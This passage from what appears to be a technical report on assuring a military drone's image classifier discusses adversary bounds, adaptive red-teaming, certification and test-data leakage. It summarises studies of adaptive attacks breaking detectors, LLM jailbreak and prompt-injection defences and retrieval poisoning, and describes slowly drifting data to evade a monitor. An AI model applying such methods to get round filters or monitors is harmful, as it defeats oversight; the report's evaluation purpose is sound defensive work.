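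Other recent work gives no simple rule for predicting whether resistance to one kind of change will extend to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one family of striped patterns improved resistance to several unrelated kinds of change, while training on distortions from JPEG compression harmed it. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a study of conspicuous patches placed in an image, adding random noise during training did not help the model against patches and noise absent from its training. Researchers have therefore begun to test more widely. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), for example, used 23 kinds of change on six datasets. For the drone, the sensible default is to treat resistance to one kind of change as evidence about that kind only, until someone tests the others.

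### Enemies who stepped outside

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes a trial by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a detector to train it to recognise people. On the seventh day they tried to touch the device without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

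The story comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official, so the many press versions all repeat one account. An extract from the book in PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* describes the Marines' tricks as outside the system's testing regime. Eight successes are a small sample. The zero-failure formula, applied to detections instead of failures, supports only the claim that the detector would catch fewer than about 31% of such approaches, at 95% confidence. That bound assumes eight independent attempts, but some of the Marines worked in pairs. Scharre warned that the result didn't show what AI could do in 2023, let alone now.

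The case still helps in judging a bound. The Marines had no copy of the model, no computers, and one day to think of ideas. An adversarial leg that assumed an enemy with enormous computing power and complete knowledge of the model, but limited that enemy to faint changes to pixels, would not have covered those ideas.

The second case involves no machine learning, but it shows how quickly an enemy can make a performance figure obsolete. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in writing that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided 155 mm artillery shell, had gone from 70% efficiency at hitting targets when Ukraine first used it to 6% six weeks later, because Russian forces had adapted their electronic warfare. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), a blog post, quotes the statement, including Patt's estimate that a new weapon has about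 two weeks at its peak before countermeasures appear.

The exact percentages are Patt's, but press reports also describe a decline. The Japan Times (2024) reported on two confidential Ukrainian reports, which found that Excalibur and another American guided weapon performed well at first but lost effectiveness as Russian forces adapted. Two artillery commanders said the Ukrainian military had stopped using them. A Washington Post article in the Sun Journal said that Kyiv had stopped using some Western guided munitions because of jamming.

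If "efficiency" means the share of shells that hit, a commander who planned on 70% would expect to fire about 1.4 shells per hit. At 6% he would need about 17. The 70% figure may have been accurate when gunners obtained it, but the jamming changed the conditions within weeks.

Not every enemy will adapt that quickly. Jamming was already a familiar technique when Excalibur reached Ukraine, and an enemy who has to discover how to fool an unfamiliar image classifier may need longer. But civilian experience suggests that he will keep trying. Kang and colleagues describe online advertisers who altered the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The National Academies committee expected attacks on AI to evolve rapidly, as attacks on networks did in the early 2000s.

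Adaptation raises e, the probability that the enemy is outside the bound. Suppose the drone's assessor puts e at 0.11 when the drone enters service and at 0.5 a few months later. Even if the model hasn't changed, every test result in the file is still correct, and δ is still 0.10, the adversarial doubt rises from 0.20 to 0.55. Confidence in the joined claim then can't be more than 45%.

### Whether the bound itself is the mistake

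A defender of the adversarial leg can rightly reply that every security claim needs a bound on the enemy. Without one, the claim would have to hold against an enemy who swaps his truck for a real civilian truck, and then "civilian" would be the correct label. Kang and colleagues include such a bound in their definition of an unforeseen attack, which must leave the image's correct label unchanged. A claim that the component resists every possible enemy is either false or empty, so finding that an enemy could exceed the bound isn't an objection to having one.

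On this view, the mistake happens when people pass the claim upwards without its condition. For the drone, the test engineer might report "at most 1 in 20 vehicles mislabelled with up to a tenth of the upper surface painted or netted, by an enemy without a copy of the model". The summary for the system contractor shortens this to "95% accurate against camouflage", and the programme office is told that the drone is "resistant to adversarial attack". Each person only shortened the claim, but the officer who decides whether to field the drone now has one that nobody tested.

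A reviewer can quickly find dropped limits by copying out the adversarial claim as it appears at each level of the argument and checking that every limit is still there. If one is missing, the fix is to restore it in the top-level claim or to list beside that claim the enemies the drone should not face. For example, the drone may be acceptable against irregular forces with field workshops but unproven against a state with a laboratory.

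Restoring the condition to the top-level claim fixes only the wording. A commander who reads "enemy without a copy of the model" still has to know whether the enemy he faces has one, and he is badly placed to find out. The argument therefore needs evidence from intelligence reports, captured equipment and field trials that the enemies the drone will meet fit the assumed limits. Without that evidence, the assumption is unsupported even if the top-level claim states it accurately.

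### Reporting several bounds

Since nobody knows exactly what the enemy will do, the adversarial leg should give failure rates at several bounds instead of one. Suppose the drone's developers are choosing between two components and test them with different amounts of the vehicle covered:

| Share of upper surface covered | Component X mislabels | Component Y mislabels |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5% | 4% |
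| One fifth | 8% | 25% |
| One third | 15% | 90% |

At the stated bound of one tenth, Y is slightly better. If the enemy covers a little more than expected, Y collapses while X gets gradually worse. An assessor who saw only the first row of the table would choose Y, though most who saw the whole table would choose X.

These figures are invented, but real models also change rank in this way. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models over a range of attack sizes, using the limit on overall distance, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Kang and colleagues found a model that seemed to resist slight image warping but failed under stronger warping.

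Scionis and colleagues describe an efficient way to measure accuracy at every size of change at once. For each image, they search for the smallest change that makes the model err. The accuracy at any given size is then the share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than that size. A drone tester could do the same by covering each vehicle in steps and noting when the label changes. A search may miss a smaller change that would have worked, so the real accuracy can be lower than the measured one but never higher. Whether the testers searched thoroughly is a separate question from whether they searched the right set of changes.

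Besides varying the size of the bound, the leg should include results for at least one kind of change that the developers didn't use in hardening, for an enemy who has a copy of the model, and for an enemy who combines kinds of change. Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six test attacks, because testing a model on attacks it was trained on doesn't show how it handles unforeseen ones. The extra results needn't all meet the requirement. If the component fails 60% of the time against an enemy who has a copy, the reviewer knows how much depends on keeping the model secret, and the programme office can decide how much to spend on protecting it.

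### An owner and an expiry date

A bound needs a named owner because the model's developers seldom know much about the enemy, and those who do seldom read attack reports. For the drone, the owner might be an intelligence officer who signs a statement that the bound covers the forces the drone is likely to meet, and has the authority to withdraw it. The developers shouldn't own the bound, because they have a reason to prefer one their component can satisfy. If the assurance case gives a software standard or an earlier project as the source of the bound, and no person will answer for it, the reviewer should treat e as unknown.

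The bound should also expire. A date forces someone to look again even when nothing seems to have happened, and certain events should end the bound early:

- The enemy captures a drone or obtains a copy of the model.
- Another organisation publishes the model that the developers started from.
- The drone moves to a different theatre or faces a different enemy.
- The developers retrain the component or add a new source of data.

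The Ukrainian experience suggests holding the first review within weeks of fielding instead of at the next annual inspection. It can't settle the interval for every system, since a component that works far from any enemy who could observe it may need fewer reviews. If the date passes and nobody renews the bound, the claim about attack lapses and so does the joined claim, though the ordinary-use claim can stand. The expiry date will probably have no effect unless the programme office has agreed in advance on what the drone may still do once those claims lapse.

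### Watching for signs in use

Ukrainian forces could see that Excalibur shells were missing because the craters were in the wrong place. They compared the shells' performance with earlier results and stopped firing them. A classifier that labels a military truck as civilian leaves no such evidence. The Marines' detector failed to report anyone, so an operator who relied on it would have concluded that nobody was there.

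Monitoring therefore needs a source of truth other than the component. The drone's users could take 50 random vehicles a day from its recordings and establish what they really were, using ground reports or a different sensor. If the component fails on 1 vehicle in 1,000, the claimed rate, about 5% of the daily samples will contain at least one error. If an enemy's new disguise has pushed the failure rate to 1 in 10, 99.5% of them will. One error is a reason to look more closely, and errors on several days in a row are a reason to suspend the claim. Having analysts re-examine the same images may not be enough, because a disguise that fools the component could also fool them.

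Several signs that take less effort to collect can prompt an earlier check. The operator may correct the component more often, or the share of vehicles labelled military may drop when other intelligence shows no withdrawal. The National Academies committee recommends monitors that compare the component's behaviour with set limits while it runs. It also advises testers to simulate an attack and confirm that the monitor detects it. Such monitors have limits, since the committee also found that AI models can't reliably recognise inputs unlike those in their training. Shipp and colleagues describe how an enemy can also defeat a detector that keeps learning from live data what counts as normal. The enemy alters the data so gradually that the detector never raises an alarm and comes to treat the altered data as normal. The record of the drone's normal behaviour should therefore stay fixed until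 a person decides to update it.

Someone must also have the authority to act on an alarm. The simplest arrangement is to send every confirmed error to the owner of the bound, who decides whether the enemy has exceeded it. If the enemy has, the owner adds the new disguise to the bound, and the component needs new adversarial evidence that covers it.

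## Checking whether the adversarial evidence reaches beyond known attacks

An enemy who stays inside the adversary bound can still beat the component with an attack that the testers never tried. In the drone example, the assessor put δ, the doubt in the adversarial claim if the enemy keeps to the bound, at 0.10. Most of the evidence for that figure comes from failed attacks on the component, and it is easy to give those failures too much weight.

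### What a failed attack search proves

Suppose testers design 100 paint patterns within the bound and try each on 59 randomly chosen vehicles, and the component labels every vehicle correctly. By the zero-failure formula, 59 correct labels support a failure rate of at most 1 in 20 under any one pattern, at 95% confidence. A tester might then apply the formula to the patterns too and conclude, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 3% of patterns fool the component, since none of the 100 did.

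That conclusion is valid only if the testers drew the patterns at random, and even then it applies only to the collection they drew from. The enemy searches for a pattern that works, so he can succeed even if only 1 pattern in 1,000 fools the component.

Let S be the set of attacks that the testers tried and A, as before, the set that the bound allows. Then

highest failure rate over S ≤ highest failure rate over A

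Tests measure the highest failure rate among the attacks tried, but the adversarial claim sets a limit on the failure rate under every attack it covers. A new attack can raise the measured rate, and failed attacks can't rule out a higher one unless the testers have tried every attack the claim covers.

A failed search is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely these testers were to find a weakness if there was one. Let w be the assessor's probability, before the search, that some attack inside the bound pushes failures above q. Let s be the probability that this team would find such an attack if it existed. After a search that finds nothing,

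δ = w(1 − s) / (w(1 − s) + 1 − w)

If w is 0.5, a team with s = 0.9 reduces the doubt to 0.09, while a team with s = 0.1 reduces it only to 0.47. To reach the drone's 0.10, the team needs an s of about 0.89, or nearly 0.99 if the assessor starts at w = 0.9. Nobody can calculate w or s for a new component, but past defences offer some guidance on both.

### Defences for image classifiers

Detectors are additions to a classifier that flag images an attacker has altered. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers published over the previous year. Many missed altered images even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. They then changed their attack's objective for each detector and broke all ten, both with full access to the model and without it.

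Most attack programs for images follow the gradient, a calculation of how each small change to the image would alter the model's output. A defence can spoil this calculation, for example by adding randomness, so that the attack fails even though images that fool the model still exist. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner looked for this effect in nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), they found that seven relied on it, and they got round all seven with adaptive attacks.

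Developers could have learned from these results, but when Florian Tramèr and colleagues later examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020, they found that adaptive attacks could break every one.

Across the three studies, attackers got past 30 of 32 defences. The 32 are not a random sample, because researchers may choose defences that they expect to break. The nine from one conference are probably the least selected, and attackers got past seven of them. The designers had presumably tested their defences and believed they worked. An assessor of a newly hardened component would therefore struggle to justify a w much below one half, and should set s low if only the designers had tested the defence.

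### Standard attack suites

Part of the trouble was that developers ran attacks with poor settings or too few steps. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that many models previously thought reliable scored much lower under it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still the standard tool behind RobustBench, the reference benchmark for hardened image models.

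A suite like this sets a useful minimum, but its makers chose the attacks before later defences existed. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Some recent defences double the number of classes, so that each real class has a "dummy" partner. Training steers attacked images of a cat towards the dummy cat class, and a final step converts any "dummy cat" answer back to "cat".

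AutoAttack searches for an image on which the true class no longer has the highest score. The easiest way to do this is to push the image into the dummy class, but the defence's last step turns that answer back into the correct one, so the attack meets its goal without causing an error. Yu and colleagues built an attack that pushes the image away from both the true class and its dummy partner at once. On CIFAR-10 with faint noise, one leading defence of this type classified 58.61% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the new attack.

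A search can't certify anything, as Yu and colleagues' own result shows, although they write that AutoAttack "certifies" the higher figure. The warning sign for a reviewer is a component that has an unusual output feature, such as an extra category or an option to abstain, and whose attack results come only from a standard suite.

Researchers in a neighbouring field have made the same mistake when testing defences meant to stop an attacker from reconstructing a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that evaluators used fixed attacks with fixed settings, and that simple adaptations to those attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

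### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the largest recent test of this kind, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce harmful material. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a text that the model will read, such as an email. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had tested with either a fixed list of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs with small computing budgets.

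Nasr and colleagues used four attack methods: gradient calculations, reinforcement learning, a search in which one language model proposes and revises attacks, and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. In all four, the attacker proposes texts, scores how well they did, keeps the best and tries again. The attack success rate rose above 90% against most of the defences.

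The table covers seven of the eight defences tested on a common set of office and travel tasks, with an undefended model in the first row. The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is itself a hardened model rather than an addition to Gemini or GPT-5 Mini, so its results appear separately below. The fixed attack is the standard one supplied with the tasks. The tries are the median number of attempts before the first success, excluding tasks where the search never succeeded.

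| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median tries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
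| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who relied on it would have reported a perfect score for a defence that did nothing. Some defences did help against the search. Spotlighting cut its success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard held it to 71% on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would close the gap on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

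The search also succeeded more often when the attacking model knew how the defence worked. On a third model, Llama 3.3, it beat MELON on 76% of tasks with no information about how MELON works, and on 95% when the attacking model had MELON's full description and code.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each a particular defence on a particular model. The fixed attacks succeeded in none of them, while the search, with up to 800 tries, succeeded in 69%. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, although the participants did not know that a defence might be in place.

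"Every scenario" counts a scenario as broken if a single participant succeeded, and most individual submissions failed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% worked with it. That is a large reduction on average, but an attacker who finds the 1 submission in 250 that works can use it again. The paint pattern on the enemy's trucks raises the same problem, because the adversarial leg has to limit the best attack, not the typical one.

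### Defences trained on known attacks

Three of the twelve defences rely on hardening, in which developers train the model to resist attacks they have collected or generated, hoping it will learn to resist others too. The adaptive attacks succeeded on 100% of the test requests against Circuit Breakers, in every case tried against StruQ, and on 96% of tasks against MetaSecAlign, whose reported attack success rate had been 2%. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that a separate team, Schwinn and Geisler, also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers.

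MetaSecAlign shows most clearly what the training achieved, because it is a hardened version of Llama 3.3 and Nasr and colleagues attacked both models. The fixed attack succeeded on 35% of tasks against the original and 5% against the hardened version. The adaptive search succeeded on 100% and 96% respectively, and its median number of tries rose from 14 to 37. Hardening therefore removed most of the known attack's success and made a new attack take more tries to find, but barely lowered the chance of finding one.

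Nasr and colleagues contrast this with training that generates new attacks against the current model at every step. That method has given image classifiers real resistance to the kind of attack used in training. If the drone's developers hardened the component on 40 paint patterns and the attack report shows that it resists those 40, the assessor has learned almost nothing about how it would handle a new pattern. Attacks used in training are also no longer a fair test.

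The developers can look for a new attack themselves. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, where an attacker may plant false ones. The defence cut a published attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. They then tested an attacker who knew one fact about the first layer and changed only the formatting of the false documents. All 500 altered documents passed that layer. The attacker succeeded 62% of the time against the full defence and 56% of the time against no defence.

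This attacker ran no optimisation and had no access to the models. Mohanty and colleagues describe him as "someone who read the specification", and say that stronger attackers would do at least as well. If they had stopped after the published attack, they would have reported 1%.

### A weakness that about 80 evaluations missed

A defender might expect professional security evaluation to do better than machine learning, a young field with informal testing. Secure elements are small chips that hold secret keys in passports, bank cards and login tokens, and they are supposed to protect those keys even when an attacker has the chip. Manufacturers have them certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories attack the product and grade its resistance from 1 to 5.

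*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described a weakness in the cryptographic code on chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. The time taken by one step in producing a digital signature depended on secret values, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the variation. Roche demonstrated the attack on the YubiKey 5Ci, a widely used login token. An attacker who had the token for a few minutes could record enough to recover the key and copy the token.

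Roche estimates that the weakness had existed for more than 14 years. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the vulnerable code went through about 80 certification evaluations, at level 4 for the chips that protect computers at start-up and level 5 for the rest. They also went through just under 30 smaller reviews to maintain existing certificates.

If the 80 evaluations had been independent and each had a 5% chance of finding the weakness, the chance that all of them missed it would have been under 2%. Either each evaluation's chance was much lower or, more plausibly, the evaluations were not independent, because laboratories that use similar methods on the same code tend to miss the same things. Counting 80 clean evaluations as 80 separate pieces of evidence is a mistake, like counting successive frames of a video as separate images.

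Roche also quotes an earlier academic paper on the algorithm that the Infineon code used. The researchers called the algorithm's resistance to this type of attack an open problem, but understood it to be considered safe because nobody had published such an attack. The equivalent for the drone would be a report that rates a hardening method as sound because nobody has broken it yet.

The attack needs physical possession of the token, equipment and skill, and NinjaLab, Roche's company, advised owners that using the token was still safer than not using one. By the time Roche published, the maker of the YubiKey had switched to its own code, and Infineon had written a patch.

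### Questions to ask of an attack report

A reviewer usually can't repeat the attacks, but can often tell from the report whether the attackers were any good. A simple check is to look at what happened when the testers relaxed the limits on the attacker. In a teaching study, *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small model to read handwritten digits and attacked it with increasingly large changes to the images. The table gives the model's rounded accuracy.

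| Largest change to any pixel (black to white = 1) | One-step attack | Twenty-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 94% |
| 0.10 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.15 | 60% | 32% |
| 0.20 | 28% | 6% |
| 0.30 | 2% | 0.4% |

Accuracy falls almost to zero when the attacker may make large enough changes, as it should. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image a uniform grey, which leaves the classifier guessing. If a report shows accuracy levelling off at 40% however large the change, the attack program is failing to find images that must exist, and its results for small changes can't be trusted either. The drone's testers should therefore include runs with no limit on the altered area and confirm that the attack succeeds 100% of the time.

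The stronger attack should also lower accuracy at least as much as the weaker one at every size of change, and in the table it does. At a change of 0.15, a developer who ran only the one-step attack would have reported nearly twice the true accuracy under attack, or more. Hummel and colleagues repeated the twenty-step attack from five random starting points, and the results differed by less than 0.2 points. This agreement means the attack is repeatable, but it doesn't show how much further a better attack would lower accuracy. Moving from one step to twenty had already lowered it by 28 points.

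Attackers with full access to the model should do at least as well as attackers without it, because they can ignore the extra information. If the report shows them doing worse, the full-access attack is probably following a misleading gradient. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues produced a similar reversal. People with limited information succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search that received more feedback succeeded in only 69%, so 69% was not the most that attackers could achieve.

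The reviewer also needs to know whether the red team, the people who play the enemy, knew the defence. Some developers call any attack "adaptive" if it adjusts itself while it runs, so the reviewer should ask which part of the attack the team changed because of this particular defence. If nobody can answer, the attack wasn't adapted to the defence. The reviewer can also check dates, because an attack published before the defence can't have been designed against it unless someone modified it afterwards.

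Hummel and colleagues show how a defence can look better than it is. They rounded each image to 16 shades of grey before classifying it, which raised accuracy at a change of 0.15 from 32% to 47%. But the attack used to produce those images did not account for the rounding. Hummel and colleagues present the defence only as an illustration and warn against relying on it. Someone writing an assurance case might present the same gain as evidence of protection.

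The report should also record how many people took part, how long they worked, how many tries they made, and how success grew with effort. If success was still rising when the work ended, the team stopped too early. If it had levelled off, more effort with the same method would probably have added little, but another method might still have succeeded. The automated search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 tries, in scenarios where people went on to succeed. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues as using a diverse set of adaptive attacks and verifying that they have converged.

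Someone should also check the scoring by hand. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes earned high scores without achieving anything, so they verified every success themselves. For the drone, a person should confirm that a painted truck still looks like a truck, and that the testers counted a failure whenever the component got it wrong.

The answers affect δ. Suppose the drone's red team ran only a standard suite that was older than the component, and the assessor judges that such a team would find a real weakness 1 time in 10. With w at 0.5, δ is then 0.47 instead of 0.10. If the probability that the enemy steps outside the bound is still 0.11, the adversarial doubt is 0.53, and confidence in the joined claim can't be more than 47%. The fix is a new search by people who didn't build the defence and who have access to the model, its code and its training method.

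### Whether adaptive testing is worth the cost

Developers can object that this kind of testing is expensive and never ends. Every defence needs its own attack, skilled attackers are scarce, and each fix has to be tested again. Even then, failing to find a successful attack doesn't prove that none exists. Nasr and colleagues concede this, writing that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

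The objection is weakest for the first round of work. Mohanty and colleagues' own result failed when they changed the formatting of some documents. On Gemini, the median successful search took fewer than 50 tries against every defence in the table. Roche's work on attacking the Infineon chips was spread over two years, with long pauses. The equipment cost about €10,000, not counting an expensive oscilloscope that he thinks he could have done without. That is a small sum compared with the price of a military programme. Many of the failures in the record appeared soon after somebody competent began to look.

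Later rounds of red-teaming cost more and find less, so the developers need a basis for deciding when to stop. They can use the adversary bound, which already limits the resources the enemy is assumed to have. If the bound assumes a field workshop and three months, the red team should have at least the equivalent. The claim should state the red team's effort, such as "no successful attack found by four experienced people with a full copy of the model in 60 working days", so that an officer can compare it with what he knows of the enemy.

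A red team with the same budget as the enemy won't necessarily find the attacks the enemy finds. Several hostile teams may work on the drone for years and share what they find, and a single success by any of them is enough. A red team that only equals one of those teams has an s well below 1.

Testing with a red team that has full knowledge is efficient when the component passes, because the claim then also holds up against a weaker enemy. Another objection is that such a team is unrealistically strong, since the drone's bound assumes that the enemy has no copy of the model, and in the field he may lose a truck with each try. If the component fails, the developers can run the test again under the stated limits and report both results. Mohanty and colleagues' attacker is also a reminder that an enemy may need very little knowledge to succeed.

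### What mathematical certification adds

A certificate can do what no search can. For a given image, it proves that no change up to a stated size will alter the component's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. A common technique, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large, a small change to the image can't overturn it. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the guaranteed distance is

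R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that receive the majority answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The limit p comes from the zero-failure formula. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.3% of all possible noisy copies would too. The formula is sound here because the defender, not the enemy, chooses the noise and draws it at random. With σ at 0.25, R is about 0.62.

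If the testers draw 59 vehicles at random and the component labels all of them correctly with a certificate for each, the zero-failure formula supports a q of 1 in 20 at 95% confidence, apart from a small allowance for errors in the certificates. The result covers every attack up to the certified size, including attacks that choose a different pattern for each vehicle.

The drawback is that the guaranteed distance is small. Suppose a vehicle's upper surface fills 100 by 100 pixels, and the enemy paints a tenth of it, changing each of the three colour values in those pixels by half its range. The distance between the original and painted images is about 27, more than 40 times the certified 0.62. Using 100,000 noisy copies instead of 1,000 raises R only to about 0.95. More noise would raise it further but would also make the images harder to classify. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial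 Examples* states more generally that the guaranteed distances are typically smaller than changes too faint for people to notice, and that the computation required is substantial.

Other guarantees come from a system's design. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which a language model fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They add that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks and make the system noticeably less useful. Their twelve results therefore don't show that every defence fails. A developer who can remove the enemy's route to the component should prefer that to training the component to resist attack.

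For the drone, a certificate would rule out successful attacks that make faint changes to the image file, but an enemy painting its vehicles is unlikely to use those. The evidence for the paint and netting covered by the bound would still have to come from adaptive testing. The reviewer should also check that the certificate applies to the component in service. A certificate based on 1,000 noisy copies of each vehicle image doesn't cover a drone whose processor has time for only ten, or a model that the developers have since retrained.

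## Checking whether the test data were used to harden the system

Hardening needs examples, and the most convenient ones are often the images that the component got wrong in testing and the attacks that beat it. Training on them is sensible, but it is a mistake to keep using them as evidence afterwards, because the component can learn the right answers for those examples without getting any better on new vehicles.

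### Four kinds of overlap

Test data and hardening data can overlap in four ways:

- The two sets share items, for example because two teams copied images from the same archive. This weakens the statistical leg. It also weakens the adversarial leg if the red team tried its paint patterns on vehicles from the training data.
- The two sets contain near-duplicates, such as neighbouring frames from one video. A search for identical files finds nothing, but the model has in effect seen the test image. The damage falls on the same legs as with shared items.
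- The developers train on the images that the component got wrong and then rerun the same test. This destroys the statistical leg.
- The developers harden the component against the red team's attacks and then cite its resistance to those attacks. This destroys the adversarial leg, as the defences trained on known attacks showed. If the red team built its attacks from images in the statistical test set, the developers have now trained on those images too, and both legs suffer.

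### What overlap does to the 0.1% figure

The drone's 3,000 clean images support a failure rate of at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence, only if every image could have exposed a fault. Suppose 40% of them were also in the hardening data and the component had memorised them. Those 1,200 images could not have exposed a fault, so only 1,800 count towards the bound, which rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/1800), or 0.17%. Because the component failed on none of the 3,000, the testers need to know only how many of them the developers had used, not which ones.

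Now suppose the developers saw none of the 3,000 images, but they are frames from 60 video clips, 50 from each. Frames from the same clip aren't independent, and counting each clip as one observation gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%, which is nearly fifty times the claimed bound.

| What the 3,000 clean images contain | Observations that count | Highest failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
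| Fresh, independent images | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10% already in the hardening data | 2,700 | 0.11% |
| 40% already in the hardening data | 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 90% already in the hardening data | 300 | 0.99% |
| Frames from 60 fresh clips | 60 | 4.9% |
| Frames from 60 clips, 24 of them in the hardening data | 36 | 8.0% |

One observation per clip is the cautious extreme, since the view changes as the drone moves. Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for the cases in between. With n images in groups of m, the number that count is about

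n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between failures in the same group, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 frames count as about 508 and the bound is 0.59%. With ρ at 0.5, they count as about 118 and the bound is 2.5%. A clean test can't supply ρ, because it has no failures for the testers to examine. They can estimate it from mistakes that the component made during development. If those mistakes came in long runs of neighbouring frames, ρ is close to 1.

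Overlap also lowers confidence in the joined claim. If only 1,800 images count, a component that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 16.5% chance of passing, so α rises from 0.05 to 0.165. With the assumption doubt still at 0.05, the doubt in the statistical leg rises from 0.0975 to about 0.21. If the adversarial doubt is 0.20, confidence in the joined claim lies between 59% and 79%, compared with 70% to 80% before.

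The adversarial leg loses evidence in the same way. If the developers hardened the component on 24 of the 59 vehicles on which the red team tried a paint pattern, only the other 35 count as evidence, and the bound for that pattern rises from 5% to 8.2%.

### Fixing the failures and running the same test again

Suppose the drone's component fails on 1 vehicle in 100, ten times the claimed rate. It makes about 30 mistakes on the 3,000 images and fails the test. The developers add the images it got wrong to the training data with the correct labels, retrain until the component gets them all right, and run the same test again. If retraining causes mistakes on a few other test images, they add those too and repeat the process.

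A large enough model can easily memorise all 3,000 labels in the set, so the process can end in a clean result whatever the failure rate on other vehicles. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, report that every image model they tested had enough capacity to memorise its entire training set of 50,000 images.

A component that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the test on fresh images. If the developers are allowed to fix the failures and rerun the same images, that chance can reach 100%, and the test then provides zero confidence.

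The fix may still have worked. If all 30 failures were trucks under snow, training on them might have taught the component about snow in general, and the true failure rate might now be well below 1 in 100. But the rerun would look the same if the component had only memorised the 30 pictures. A modest sample of new vehicles can tell these cases apart. If the component fails on 5 of 500 after a clean rerun, the claim of 1 in 1,000 is almost certainly false, because a component that met it would fail on 5 or more only about once in 6,000 such samples.

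*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors include two scientists from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability. A tester looking for faults picks images likely to cause failures and hands each failure to the developers. A tester measuring reliability draws images at random from the operational profile. Once the assessment is over, developers can use the reliability set to fix faults, but they can't then use it for another assessment.

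### Leaked test data in published research

Barz and Denzler measured how common near-duplicates were in CIFAR-10 and its 100-class companion, CIFAR-100. They used a small neural network to find the training image most similar to each test image, and one person then checked the pairs by eye, starting with the closest. The training set contained a match for 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100. Including repeats within the test sets, 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images were duplicates.

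Models had much lower error rates on these images than on the rest. ResNet-110, a common type of network, had an error rate of 5.3% on the whole CIFAR-10 test set but made no errors on the 286 images with a match in training. At its overall rate, it would have made about 15. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 26.1% overall and 2.9% on the matched images.

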